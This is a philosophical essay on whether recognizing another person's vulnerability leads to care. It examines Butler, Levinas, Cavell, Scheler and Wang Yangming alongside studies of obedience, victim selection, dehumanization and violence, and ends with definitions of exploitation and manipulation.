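Klein is more useful to Butler in explaining why we protect others. In Klein's account, guilt makes me want the other person to survive, because I have felt how close I came to destroying her. But Klein seems to make this a form of self-interest, in which I keep the other person alive because I need her. Butler admits that on this account I probably care rather little about the other person as such (p. 45).

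To escape this, Butler denies that there is a self-contained "I" whose survival could be the point. I consist in my relations to others, so when I preserve your life I am not simply serving my own. But Butler has to add that I may lose you and any number of other people and still survive, provided I do not lose every possible "you" (p. 44). This is plainly true, since widows and orphans go on living, but it removes most of the argument's force. If I need some other people in order to exist, I have a reason not to destroy everyone, but that reason does not protect the particular person in front of me.

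*Frames of War* also uses Klein in a second way, which depends less on self-interest. A person can admit her own aggression and use that knowledge to protect the people she loves from it. Butler contrasts this with "moral sadism", in which a person persecutes others and regards it as virtue (p. 177). In a quarrel, for example, one parent might leave the room because he knows he is about to say something unforgivable, while another might say it and call it discipline.

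In *The Force of Nonviolence* (2020), Butler returns to Klein, drawing mainly on her 1937 essay on love, guilt and reparation, to ask what leads anyone to preserve another person's life. According to Klein, when I put myself in someone else's place, I also revisit my own early history, and by looking after her I try to make good the harm I once did, or wished to do, to people I loved. The hostility remains alongside the wish to repair. Butler also argues against the usual exception for self-defense, because people who claim it rarely mean only themselves. They include their families and then people who resemble them, but leave out everyone else. Butler now treats vulnerability as a feature of relations, since one is always vulnerable to someone or something.

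Reparation is a more believable motive for care than fear for oneself, and it can explain why people who are far from gentle also care for others. But it only describes what moves some people, under fairly fortunate conditions. If a man has no wish to make reparation, Klein can explain what went wrong with him, but the fact that he lacks the wish doesn't show that he ought to behave better.

### From "she is vulnerable" to "I ought to protect her"

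Butler makes a separate concession about this "ought". A generalized precariousness implies, but "does not directly entail", certain norms, and it is not enough to say that life is precarious and must therefore be preserved (*Frames of War*, p. 33). The inference that Butler declines to make would go roughly like this:

1. This woman is vulnerable, so what other people do can harm or help her.
2. I have noticed that she is.
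3. I am one of the people who could harm or help her.
4. Therefore I ought to protect her.

A swindler can accept every premise of the argument and still reject its conclusion that exposure calls for care. In fact, he relies on those premises, because they describe his opportunity. The argument lacks a premise that when someone is open to harm or help from me, I have a reason to help her whether or not I feel like it. David Hume complained in 1739–40 that moral writers pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step, and the same step is unexplained here.

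The swindler correctly detects that someone is vulnerable, but he does not acknowledge her vulnerability, which would mean treating it as making a claim on him. A person can acknowledge a claim and still fail to meet it, as most of us do when we walk past a beggar and feel bad about it.

Levinas appears to need no extra premise to show that exposure calls for care, because for him nobody meets a face without coming under its command. But that makes acknowledging the command part of what he means by meeting a face. A swindler may reply that he has not met a face in that sense. He has looked at a woman's features and concluded that she is lonely and has savings. Levinas would say that she addressed him all the same. That may be right, but it is a moral claim about the swindler, and he could know everything about her without accepting it.

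In *Violence and the Philosophical Imaginary* (2012), the American philosopher Ann Murphy raised this objection to the whole family of theories. She argues that an awareness of vulnerability can move people to violence as readily as to generosity, and that no definite rule of conduct follows from it. Butler concedes the same point, but Murphy draws a more discouraging conclusion from it.

Moya Lloyd (2019), in *Towards a Cultural Politics of Vulnerability*, asks why the experience of depending on others would lead to a nonviolent encounter with them, when it might just as well lead to self-preservation at any cost. She looks for an answer in Butler's acknowledged debt to Spinoza, who distinguished the desire to preserve one's own being from the desire to help other people and join them to oneself in friendship. If Butler has adopted both, care has a source separate from self-preservation.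 But critics of Spinoza have suspected that the second desire reduces to the first, because helping others is usually a good way to stay safe.

Lloyd's main objection is that Butler studies how power determines which ethical encounters take place but takes the ethical demand itself for granted. She is right that the inference from exposure to obligation has a gap. She proposes investigating the desire to exist as a product of particular historical practices, but this would help less than she expects. A history of that desire might explain how people came to feel obliged to one another, but it could not show that they are obliged.

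In a 2007 article, Catherine Mills asked how Butler can call for nonviolence while holding that social norms, such as those of gender, make us who we are with a certain violence. In reply, Butler doubts that all norms are violent (p. 169). Butler also argues that norms have to act on us again and again, and that people can vary what they must repeat. A person formed by violence therefore need not pass it on, and Butler adds that the person's responsibility not to do so may be all the more pressing (p. 167).

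The reply is right about what is possible, since many people whose parents beat them do not beat their own children. But it uses the word "responsibility" without arguing for it. A mother who was beaten ought not to hit her son, because of what it would do to him, and she would have the same reason if her childhood had been happy.

### Goodin and Gilson

The political philosopher Robert Goodin states the missing premise explicitly. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that we have a special responsibility toward people whose interests are particularly vulnerable to our actions and choices, and that this responsibility grows with how much we can affect them. Many philosophers had traced special duties to voluntary commitments such as promises and contracts. Goodin thinks vulnerability explains these duties better, along with others that nobody chose. On his account, I owe help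 to a stranger drowning beside my boat because she depends on me, even though I promised her nothing.

With this premise, the inference is valid. The premise also implies that the more the swindler learns about how to affect the woman, the more he owes her. But he never agreed to the premise, and Goodin can support it only by showing how well it fits duties that the rest of us already accept. The premise may also imply duties that we don't have. A man hopelessly in love can be more vulnerable to one woman's choices than to anyone else's, but she does not have to marry him. A baker is vulnerable to a rival who might open across the street, but the rival has no duty to stay away. Goodin's principle therefore needs an account of which interests have a claim to protection, and vulnerability alone does not provide one.

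Erinn Gilson reviewed Ann Murphy's *Violence and the Philosophical Imaginary* in 2013 and set out her own theory in *The Ethics of Vulnerability* (2014). She defines vulnerability as a basic openness to being affected, for good or ill. People who equate it with weakness try to become invulnerable, partly by ignoring reminders that they are vulnerable. This also makes them less responsive to other people's troubles. For Gilson, then, people have to admit their own vulnerability before they can respond properly to anyone else's.

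This fits with what Butler writes about people who see weakness only in others, and it suggests a way to respond to them. However, it addresses the motive to care, not the obligation. Admitting one's own vulnerability is also not enough to produce that motive, since a torturer may know from his own body exactly what hurts and have no illusions about being vulnerable himself.

### Butler's reply

Butler responds partly by no longer relying on the inference from vulnerability to care, since admitting that people can be injured does not guarantee a politics of nonviolence (*Frames of War*, p. 178). Nonviolence would have to start from my understanding of the violence I might do to lives bound up with mine, including those of people I never chose and never knew (p. 179). Butler also doubts that nonviolence can be a principle, if that means a rule applied with the same confidence everywhere, and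 describes it as an appeal that we may or may not be in a condition to hear (p. 165).

This leads to the most practical disagreement with Levinas. He holds that the other person's claim binds me before I know anything about it. Butler allows that this may be "formally true" but finds it useless to someone who lacks the conditions for responding (p. 179). Those conditions include what she has seen and heard, and in what form. This is a good point about motives, and it gives reformers something to work on. But a person who cannot hear the appeal may still be obligated, and Levinas would insist that she is.

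Butler bases the obligation on equality. *Frames of War* concludes that nonviolence comes from "the apprehension of equality in the midst of precariousness" (p. 181). Every life is precarious, so if I claim protection because mine is, I cannot consistently deny that you have the same claim. For Butler, the obligation is to secure, on equal terms, what people need in order to live, such as food, shelter, work and medical care. It does not require us to preserve everything that can die, which would be impossible (pp. 21–23).

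Equality is a premise that could connect seeing vulnerability with protecting the vulnerable, and Butler presents it as normative (p. 13). It is most effective against those who claim a right for themselves and refuse it to others. In Butler's example, the United States guarded its own sovereignty while crossing other countries' borders (p. 47). The premise is less effective against someone who claims no rights and only intends to win. Equality alone also does not require protection, because a world that protected nobody would treat everyone alike. Butler has to add that it is bad for people to come to harm. Hardly anyone would dispute this in general, but the swindler, who sees the woman's situation clearly, does not treat it as a reason to leave her alone.

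## Knowing that someone is vulnerable without caring about it

A swindler and a widow's sister both recognize that the widow is lonely and has savings, but in different senses. The swindler detects her vulnerability without acknowledging it as a claim on him. Her sister acknowledges the claim and also responds with care, by telephoning every evening. A person can acknowledge such a claim without responding with care.

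### Cavell on knowing and acknowledging

In his 1969 essay *Knowing and Acknowledging*, the American philosopher Stanley Cavell came to this distinction from an old puzzle about whether anyone can know that another person is in pain. The skeptic says no, because I can never have your pain. Cavell imagines two brothers, First and Second, who are so connected that Second feels whatever happens to First and nothing else. When someone whips First, both of them writhe, so Second has First's pain, which the skeptic said was impossible.

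Sharing First's pain does Second no good. Witherspoon explains in *From Deflection to Acknowledgment* that Second is simply in pain, and First is no longer separate enough from him to be somebody else who is suffering. First is no better off, because, as Day (2012) points out in *Zhenzhi and Acknowledgment in Wang Yangming and Stanley Cavell*, he would have to deduce his brother's pain from his own, which would get in the way of attending to him. So when we want someone to know that we are suffering, we are not asking them to feel the same thing.

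For Cavell, suffering "makes a claim upon me" (p. 263). I must do or reveal something, besides being certain of it. His everyday example is a teacher who knows from his watch that he is late for class but can still walk in as if nothing had happened. If he says "I know I'm late", he acknowledges it, although he may be late again next week. Acknowledgement requires knowledge and goes beyond it (pp. 256–257). Witherspoon notes that without the knowledge, even useful behavior is not a response. A man who turns off his music because he wants to sleep may end the misery of a neighbor with a migraine, but he has not responded to her pain.

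Cavell also uses "acknowledgment" for a standard by which we judge responses. In a passage that Saito quotes in *Acknowledgment Beyond Empathy*, Cavell lists sympathy, Schadenfreude and nothing at all as things one may feel when another person suffers. Someone who doesn't know about the suffering may just lack information, but someone who fails to acknowledge it shows something like callousness, exhaustion or indifference. A man who laughs when a stranger falls on the ice, for example, knows that the stranger has fallen but fails to acknowledge the stranger's pain.

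Too much interest in the facts about someone can even get in the way of caring about them. In Roman Polanski's film *Chinatown* (1974), a detective slaps a woman again and again until she tells him who the girl in her house is. He learns that the girl is both the woman's daughter and her sister, because the woman's father raped her. *I Want to Know More About You* (2018), an essay on Cavell and the film, asks whether a consuming desire to know someone can keep us from acknowledging her, as the detective's very nearly does in this scene.

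### Levinas and Burggraeve on recognition

In *Totality and Infinity*, Levinas allows for recognizing someone's need and refusing to help. When a stranger, a widow or an orphan looks to me for help, I recognize that look by either giving or refusing, and the choice is mine (p. 77). This seems to conflict with what he writes two pages earlier, "To recognize the Other is to give," where he adds that one gives as if to a master or a lord (p. 75). The two statements are consistent if I recognize someone through what I do with my possessions. If a hungry man stands before me and I have bread, whatever I do with it is my answer to him, even if I refuse to share it.

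Levinas's recognition is closer to acknowledgement than to care, and it is compatible with very bad treatment. He writes that even someone hearing his own death sentence is "respected" in being spoken to (p. 69, his quotation marks). The demand is always there in the encounter, but he never promises that anyone will meet it.

Burggraeve groups diagnosis with detection, because diagnosing someone means reading their countenance. He adds that the insight I gain lets me "manipulate and blackmail" the other person, and he calls this the tragedy of human understanding (p. 36). He even treats thorough knowledge of someone as an exercise of power in itself, which is too strong. A doctor who learns that a patient is allergic to penicillin gains the power to protect him or kill him, but she wrongs him only if she misuses that power.

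### Cognitive and affective empathy

Psychologists make a similar division within empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, while affective empathy is having a feeling in response, usually one that resembles the other person's. Concern, which is wanting things to go better for that person, is different from both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* suggests that the arrival of the word "empathy" made it easier to separate gathering information about other people's experiences from using that information ethically.

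Throop and Zahavi object to this division in *Dark and Bright Empathy*, arguing that "cognitive empathy" is so broad that it covers any way of finding out about people's minds. They follow the early phenomenologists, who thought of empathy as a kind of perception, such as seeing the anger in someone's face directly, without inferring it or becoming angry. In this sense, a seducer who watches a woman across the table empathizes with her, while an internet scammer who never sees his victim mostly guesses and infers. Both uses of the word still keep empathy separate from kindness. Asked whether sadists lack empathy, the philosopher Taliaferro (2011) answered that it depends on whether the word includes caring, so part of the popular dispute about cruel people and empathy is about what the word means.

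### The thesis, and some people who do not fit it

The main question is whether everyone who truly sees another person's vulnerability is moved by it. If so, people are cruel only when they fail to see their victim's vulnerability. George Orwell illustrated this view well in "Looking Back on the Spanish War" (1943). An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench, half dressed, and ran along the parapet holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He wrote that he had come to Spain to shoot Fascists, but that a man holding up his trousers is visibly a fellow creature. He admitted that he was also a poor shot and was thinking about getting back to his own lines.

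A torturer can recognize that someone is vulnerable without caring about it. Throop and Zahavi observe that an eye for slight changes of expression would help an interrogator who wants to inflict psychological harm. He is more effective if he can see what the prisoner fears, for instance by noticing that the prisoner didn't react to a threat against himself but did react to a mention of his daughter.

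A confidence trickster who targets a lonely widow must know what she longs for and what would make her suspicious, but he does not need her to suffer. He may prefer that she stay cheerful until he has her money, and he would be content if she never found out. Her loneliness interests him only because he can exploit it.

Levinas's own description of hatred does not help the thesis. The hater wants the other person to suffer and to know it. "To inflict suffering is not to reduce the Other to the rank of object," Levinas writes (*Totality and Infinity*, p. 239), because the victim must witness her own suffering. A man who burns down his former wife's house and posts her a photograph of it needs her to see it. Levinas concludes that hatred is insatiable and logically absurd, because the hater wants his victim to be a mere thing and also to feel what it is like to become one, and he cannot have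 both. Even if the wish is absurd, people can want incompatible things for years, and this wish depends on the hater seeing clearly that his victim has an inner life.

### Scheler's argument about cruelty

The German philosopher Max Scheler turned such cases into a general argument a century ago in *The Nature of Sympathy*, which Throop and Zahavi cite against the idea that the dark side of empathy is a recent discovery (pp. 8, 14). Nobody can enjoy something he is unaware of, so a cruel person who enjoys another's suffering must be aware of it, and his pleasure grows as he senses the pain growing. Awareness of another's pain therefore does not guarantee sympathy.

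Scheler distinguished cruelty from insensitivity and brutality, which people often confuse with it. A person with melancholia may be insensitive because he is too absorbed in his own feelings to notice anyone else's. A brutal person notices what others feel but disregards it. Scheler thought brutality required this awareness, so a man who really mistook someone for a log and treated him as one would not be brutal.

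The argument rests on a distinction between grasping a feeling and sharing it. Zahavi (2010), in *Empathy, Embodiment and Interpersonal Understanding*, explains this distinction with one of Scheler's examples. A mother and father stand beside the body of their child. A friend comes in and sees their despair without feeling it himself. What he feels in response is a separate question. Similarly, when I see that a neighbor is furious, I may become furious too, or I may become frightened.

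Scheler may require more than his argument needs. A man who writes poison-pen letters never sees his victims' faces and still enjoys imagining them at the breakfast table, so imagining the victim can be enough for cruelty. In *The Dark Sides of Empathy*, Fritz Breithaupt quotes an anonymous blogger who wrote in 2015 that he understood and felt the pain and fear his imagined victims would go through, and that this aroused him. One blog post about fantasies is poor evidence about violent people in general, but it describes an emotional response to imagined pain that includes no wish to relieve it. Adding affective empathy to cognitive empathy would therefore not be enough to defend the thesis either.

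### "That is not true recognition"

A defender of the thesis can reply that the torturer and the hater have not truly recognized anyone. The Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) held a general version of this view. His pupil Xu Ai objected that people know perfectly well that they should care for their parents, yet fail to do it. Wang answered that those who are supposed to know but do not act "simply do not yet know". Day applies this to a man who is angry with someone and refuses to help when that person falls and is hurt. Day grants that the man is aware of the other's pain but denies that he has what Wang calls real knowing, since someone who had it would not ignore the pain.

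As a claim about how people behave, this is circular. The only evidence that the angry man lacks real knowing is that he did not help, so no unhelpful person could count against the doctrine. Day thinks Wang meant it mainly as teaching, to stop his pupils from taking credit for moral knowledge they never used. The doctrine may be worth teaching for that purpose, but it doesn't give a prisoner grounds to hope that his interrogator will soften after coming to understand him better.

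To escape the circle, the defender needs a way to identify true recognition before seeing what the person does. Neither accuracy nor vividness is enough, since the torturer's recognition is accurate and that of Breithaupt's blogger is vivid. Requiring knowledge of the particular person instead of a type doesn't help, because a man who has been married for twenty years can know exactly which remark will hurt his wife most. Catching the other person's distress isn't enough either, since someone who catches it may simply leave the room to feel better. The defender could add that true recognition includes seeing the pain as a reason to stop. That would exclude all these cases, but only by making being moved part of the definition.

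Cavell's later work offers a better defense. Witherspoon reports that Cavell became dissatisfied with his 1969 essay because he had not gone far enough into the idea that what philosophers picture as ignorance of another person, an absence, is often the presence of something, "namely the refusal of knowledge". Such a refusal can leave traces independent of whether the person helps. He looks away, changes the subject, calls a prisoner "the package", or avoids learning a name. Where we find such traces, we can fairly say that he has not faced what he knows, and we might predict that he would find it harder to go on if he had to face it.

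This makes the reply principled for people who look away, but it remains circular for a torturer who leans in to watch. The defender may insist that the torturer is avoiding something too, the pain's claim on him. But that reduces the thesis to the tautology that people who treat suffering as a claim on them do so.

### Milgram brings the victim closer

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962 tested something close to the prediction about people who look away. Each volunteer believed he was helping with a study of learning. He was told to punish a "learner" for wrong answers with electric shocks that rose in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In one series, Milgram moved the learner closer to the volunteer but kept the orders the same, testing forty men in each version.

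| Where the learner was | Men who went on to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In the next room, silent except for pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| In the next room, protesting audibly | 25 of 40 |
| In the same room, a few feet away | 16 of 40 |
| In the same room, with the volunteer forcing his hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 |

Obedience fell by more than half from the first version to the last, which supports the view that facing a victim restrains people. But hearing the learner's protests through the wall made almost no difference, although the volunteers learned a good deal from them about his suffering. Obedience dropped when he was in the room. Even then, many men turned their heads awkwardly to avoid seeing him, which fits Cavell's idea of avoidance.

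Milgram offered several explanations for the drop. The sight of the learner may have made his pain more vivid or harder to put out of mind. But the learner could now also see the volunteer, and it may be harder to hurt a person who is watching. In that case, shame was part of what restrained the volunteers, and shame depends more on the volunteer's own exposure than on the learner's. The last version also required the volunteer to use physical force, which was a further change. The experiment therefore shows that nearness restrains people, but not that seeing vulnerability does.

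A different version of Milgram's experiment bears more directly on temptation. Forty men had a scientist's permission to shock a stranger strapped into a chair next door, but they chose the level themselves, with no order to raise it. Thirty-eight never went beyond 150 volts, the point at which the stranger first demanded to be let out, and most stopped well before it. This suggests that most people aren't tempted by another person's defenselessness, at least when an experimenter is sitting nearby.

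Researchers disagree about whether the volunteers believed the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed an unpublished study from Milgram's papers and reported that volunteers who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to defy the experimenter. This too suggests that recognizing another person's pain encourages restraint, though volunteers who obeyed had a motive to say afterward that they had suspected a trick.

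Nobody has repeated the whole series with the victim at different distances, for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger's partial replication of 2009 found 70 percent of participants ready to go past 150 volts, but he kept the learner in the next room. Mel Slater and colleagues (2006) used a virtual woman who the participants knew was not real. All eleven participants who could communicate with her only by text gave every shock, whereas six of the twenty-three who could see and hear her stopped early. The difference is in the same direction as Milgram's, but with so few people it could be due to chance.

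### Judging victims by their walk

Milgram's volunteers were ordinary men under orders, whereas Betty Grayson and Morris Stein's *Attracting Assault* (1981) drew on the judgment of men who had attacked strangers. Grayson and Stein secretly filmed sixty pedestrians, for a few seconds each, in a part of New York with many assaults. A group of prisoners first helped them draw up a ten-point scale, in the prisoners' own terms, of how easy a person would be to attack. Then 53 men in prison for violent assaults on strangers rated the films. Their ratings agreed well enough to identify a group of likely victims, and trained analysts compared this group's movements with those of the other pedestrians. The likely victims tended to take strides that were unusually long or short for their bodies, to lift their feet instead of swinging them, and to move in a less coordinated way.

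The study shows that violent men shared an idea of who was vulnerable, but not that they were right, because nobody knew whether the pedestrians had ever been attacked. Angela Book and colleagues partly addressed this question in *Psychopathy and Victim Selection* (2013). They showed 47 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Ontario short films of people walking, then compared the inmates' ratings with the walkers' own reports of past victimization. Inmates with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, such as manipulativeness and lack of remorse, judged more accurately and were more likely to mention the person's walk as a reason. An earlier study by members of the same group had found a similar link among male students.

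This is the most direct evidence against the thesis, since the men who cared least about others were the best at detecting their vulnerability. The evidence is limited, though, because the inmates saw only a dozen walkers. An assault may also have changed how some of the walkers moved, in which case the inmates detected the effects of past harm rather than what had made those people targets. In contrast, Amy Dawel and colleagues (2012) combined 26 studies and found that people with psychopathic traits are on average somewhat worse at recognizing emotions, including fear, in faces and voices. A callous person may therefore be good at spotting easy targets but worse than most people at recognizing their fear.

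Neither gait study examined whether the inmates wanted to hurt the people they picked out. A police officer who trains bodyguards might give the same ratings. The studies are about detection, and they support the idea of vulnerability as a temptation only in the weak sense that someone already looking for a victim finds it useful.

Research on empathy and aggression fits this separation. David Vachon and colleagues (2014) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of only about −0.11, so empathy accounts for roughly one percent of the variation in aggression. The questionnaires may measure empathy badly, since an aggressive person can choose the answers that sound kind. Even so, if cruelty were mainly a lack of feeling for others, we would expect a much stronger correlation.

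### Whether violence needs dehumanization

If seeing a person as human restrains us, people who commit atrocities must stop seeing their victims that way. The psychologist Herbert Kelman (1973) argued that dehumanization weakens the ordinary restraints on killing, and an experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues (1975) supported this. Male students gave stronger shocks to a group they had overheard an experimenter call animalistic than to a group he had called perceptive and understanding. The organizers of the Rwandan genocide likewise called Tutsis cockroaches.

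The philosopher Kate Manne, in *Down Girl* (2017), attacks the assumption behind this explanation. She argues that seeing someone as human means seeing her as capable of friendship and love, but also as a possible rival, traitor or usurper. Only human beings can be insubordinate or betray us. Manne is mainly concerned with men who punish women for withholding attention or obedience that the men think they are owed. Such a man recognizes that the woman has a mind of her own, and he is enraged because she has used it to refuse him. Manne can allow that recognizing someone as human gives us some motive to treat her well, but hostile motives may outweigh it, and some of them arise from the same recognition.

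In *The New Yorker* in 2017, the psychologist Paul Bloom similarly argued that the sadism of treating people as vermin depends on knowing that they are not vermin. In Vienna in 1938, crowds forced Jews to scrub the pavements on their knees and stood around jeering. Rats cannot be humiliated, so a crowd that really saw its victims as rats would have had no reason to stay and watch. Scheler's argument about cruelty leads to the same conclusion.

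Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguish two kinds of violence in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. Instrumental violence serves some other goal, as when a robber shoots a man for his wallet. People commit moral violence because they believe the victim deserves it. In five experiments, participants were more willing to harm victims for gain when the victims seemed less human, but not more willing to harm them as punishment.

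If dehumanizing a victim makes it easier to hurt him for money, as the first of these findings indicates, then seeing him as human must have been holding some people back. It is less clear what the second finding supports. *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, the researchers' own account in Behavioral Scientist, says that moral violence emerges only when perpetrators see their victims as able to think and feel. The Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims' Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All* calls the evidence inconclusive on whether humanizing victims increases moral violence. That caution is right, because a finding that dehumanization makes no difference to punishment does not show that seeing a person as human encourages it.

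The only replication of the experiment by Rai and colleagues succeeded. Felix Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) ran it as one of 26 replications of online experiments from the same journal, and nearly half of the others failed. That is encouraging, but the participants only reported what they would be willing to do, and a person who approves of a punishment on a screen may be unable to carry it out.

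Some evidence also links dehumanization to the wish to punish. Nour Kteily and colleagues (2015) showed Americans a drawing of an ape evolving in stages into a man and asked them to place various groups on it. On average, they placed Arabs about ten points below Americans on a 100-point scale, and those who rated Arabs or Muslims lower were more inclined to support harsh measures against them, including after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Much of that support must have been moral in Rai's sense. But the study was correlational, and people may dehumanize their enemies because they want revenge.

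Alexander Landry and colleagues (2022), in *Dehumanization and Mass Violence*, found that Nazi propaganda referred less and less to Jews' capacity for feelings and experiences in the years before the Holocaust. Once the killing had begun, it increasingly presented Jews as able to plan and intend. Whether the Nazis saw Jews as human therefore has no single answer, because their propaganda played down Jews' capacity to suffer while emphasizing their capacity to plot. The pattern also suggests that the propagandists wanted to keep readers from noticing Jews' vulnerability, which they would hardly have needed to hide if it were the main thing drawing people to violence.

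Manne, Bloom and Rai therefore support Levinas less than they first appear to. They make it plausible that people attack others *as* human beings, which fits his 1961 claim that one can wish to kill only someone who escapes one's power. But the victims in their examples have offended or betrayed someone, or seem to have. Levinas's later remark would lead one to expect that some people want to hurt a person simply because that person is defenseless, and nobody in these studies wants to.

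### Collins on fear and easy victims

The American sociologist Randall Collins comes closest to explaining why defenselessness attracts attackers. In *Violence* (2008), he studied photographs, video recordings and eyewitness accounts of fights, riots and battles, and concluded that people are mostly bad at violence. When two hostile people come face to face, they grow tense and frightened, and usually bluster, trade insults and back off. When they do fight, they are often clumsy and soon stop. Collins attributes this to a deep human tendency to synchronize with whoever is in front of us, which conflicts with direct confrontation. He notes that executioners often hood their victims or shoot them from behind.

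This is evidence of restraint, although the restraint need not be moral. A man who cannot bring himself to punch a stranger who is looking at him may feel only fear and confusion. Collins also relied on a claim by the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall that no more than a quarter of infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical action. Other historians have since doubted that Marshall collected the data to support it. The video evidence does not depend on Marshall, but it may not be representative, because people film some kinds of fights much more often than others.

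Collins argues that violence happens when people find a way around the tension, most often by finding a weak victim. By weakness he means a loss of composure more than a lack of muscle. A person who cringes, freezes or falls down lets the attacker set the rhythm of the encounter. Robbers therefore look for people who are alone and can be startled, and school bullies return to the child who visibly gives way. The prisoners who rated pedestrians by their walk may have been looking for a similar weakness.

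The most violent cases begin with the attackers' fear. Soldiers who have been under fire for hours, or police officers at the end of a car chase, suddenly find their opponent helpless and release their tension in an attack that continues long after it has served any purpose. Collins calls this a forward panic. Jacob might have done the same if, after a sleepless night, he had found Esau alone and unarmed. Helplessness does set off the violence here, but only because the attackers were afraid of the victim a few minutes earlier.

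A gang that beats a drunk in a doorway has no reason to fear him. According to Collins, its members want to show each other that they are fighters, but most possible opponents would frighten them. They can hit a man who can barely stand without feeling the tension that usually stops a fight. His weakness explains why they chose him and perhaps why they did not stop, but they already wanted to hit someone. If Collins is right, what Levinas called a temptation is mostly the removal of an obstacle to violence, and a person with no wish to hit anyone could see the same man and notice only that he needed a blanket.

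## How exploitation and manipulation use vulnerability

An exploiter loses his income if his victim dies or learns to refuse him, whereas a murderer wants his victim not to exist. A man who sells a drunk bottles on credit against the drunk's pension gains far more than a gang that beats the drunk in a doorway, but he needs the drunk to stay alive, keep drinking and go on trusting him.

By the standards of *Totality and Infinity*, exploitation is only a partial negation, closer to sawing planks than to murder. Levinas's claim that one can wish to kill only the Other does not apply to exploitation, since people also exploit coal seams, tax loopholes and gaps in a chess opponent's defense. But some of what an exploiter uses, such as the trust a swindler needs from a victim, can come only from someone who was able to withhold it.

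Levinas's later remark that defenselessness is itself a temptation fits exploitation better than it fits killing, because profit gives people a reason to seek out the weak. Burggraeve's self-interested observer is a poor model for a murderer but a good one for the man selling the bottles. This temptation is rather ordinary, however, since the man would sell just as gladly to a sober customer who would pay as much.

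### Rhetoric, ruse and seduction

Levinas describes rhetoric as a way of talking that approaches the other person "obliquely" instead of facing him (p. 70). His examples include propaganda, flattery and diplomacy. A flatterer does not treat his listener as a thing, because he is talking to him and wants him to say yes. Levinas thinks this makes flattery worse, because pushing a stone does it no violence, while rhetoric corrupts the listener's freedom by treating it as something with a nature that one can study. A salesman does this when he learns that recently divorced men will pay extra for a fast car and changes his pitch to suit them. Levinas sums up rhetoric as "ruse, emprise, and exploitation" (p. 72), where "emprise" means a hold over someone.

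Later in the book, Levinas describes ruse and ambush as the essence of war (p. 225). A fighter cannot simply calculate the forces against him, because his opponent is scheming too and may not be where the blow lands. Violence therefore applies only to a being "both graspable and escaping every hold" (p. 223), and Levinas concludes that it can aim only at a face. He had already said this about the wish to kill, and here he extends it to all violence. But he also says that violence proceeds from unlimited negation, which is hard to believe of manipulation such as flattering someone to get a promotion.

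His pages on commerce suit exploitation better. A person's will also exists in what she makes, signs and does with her body, and other people can use all of these for their own purposes. Threats and seduction act in the gap between the will and its works (p. 229). When a contractor bribes a clerk, the clerk signs the permit with his own hand, but his signature now serves the contractor's plan. Violence of this kind "recognizes, but bends the will", and money or threats can eventually bring someone to sell himself as well as his products. The contractor recognizes the clerk in one sense, since he knows that the clerk could refuse, but he does not treat the clerk's weakness for money as making any claim on him.

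Levinas had addressed the same problem in his 1953 essay "Freedom and Command" (in English in *Collected Philosophical Papers*, 1987). There he describes war as taking hold of what is strong in someone through what is weak in him, by looking for his Achilles' heel (p. 19). He also describes a tyrant who can use love and wealth as well as torture and hunger. Someone who obeys an order she hates still knows it comes from outside her. The tyrant has gone further when she loves him so much, or has lived in fear so long, that his orders feel like her own wishes. Levinas writes that "the supreme violence is in that supreme gentleness" (p. 16).

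He thinks such a tyrant defeats himself, because once nobody can refuse him, there is no longer anyone in front of him (p. 17). This resembles his argument that a victim escapes the murderer at the moment of death. This defeat may trouble a tyrant who wants people to admire him freely, but the man with the bottles wants only the pension.

Levinas explains well why exploiting a person differs from using a tool, but his account is too broad. He says no discourse is free of rhetoric, and he counts teaching as rhetoric. A midwife who calms a frightened woman and a salesman who calms a doubtful customer may speak in the same tone. Levinas offers no test for telling them apart, though analytic philosophers have proposed several.

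### Definitions of exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. This benefit distinguishes exploitation from abuse. Senior doctors who insult medical students abuse them but gain nothing from it in any normal sense, whereas a hospital that works its interns long hours for low pay does gain.

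Exploitation does not always leave its victim worse off. The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer made cases where the victim benefits central to his book *Exploitation* (1996). Suppose someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if the seller had never come along, because her life is worth more to her than $1,000. She is worse off only compared with a fair sale, so Wertheimer's account needs a way to determine what would have been fair.

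In a 1661 tract, John Locke argued that the fair price is the going market rate. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near famine than in Ostend, which had no shortage, but that a man who sells a hundred-pound anchor for five thousand pounds because the buyer's ship is in distress wrongs the buyer. Another view is that a fair price lets both sides gain equally. This gives a strange result for the hiker, who might have paid everything she owned. Even at $1,000 she gains far more than the seller, so he would be the one with a complaint.

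Wood (1995) leaves fairness out of his definition of exploitation. To exploit a person is to use that person or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. It is not wrong by definition, although we generally think it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. His definition explains why the sale in the desert would still look ugly if an economist proved that the price was fair. But it also seems to cover a baker, who earns his living from people's hunger. Mikhail Valdman's definition, which *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) examines, handles the baker better. Valdman defines wrongful exploitation as extracting excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse, and the baker's customers can usually go to another shop.

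### Definitions of manipulation

Definitions of exploitation mostly concern what someone gains from another person's weakness, while definitions of manipulation concern how he gets that person to act. Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) shows that they disagree about what guilt trips, flattery, nagging and peer pressure have in common.

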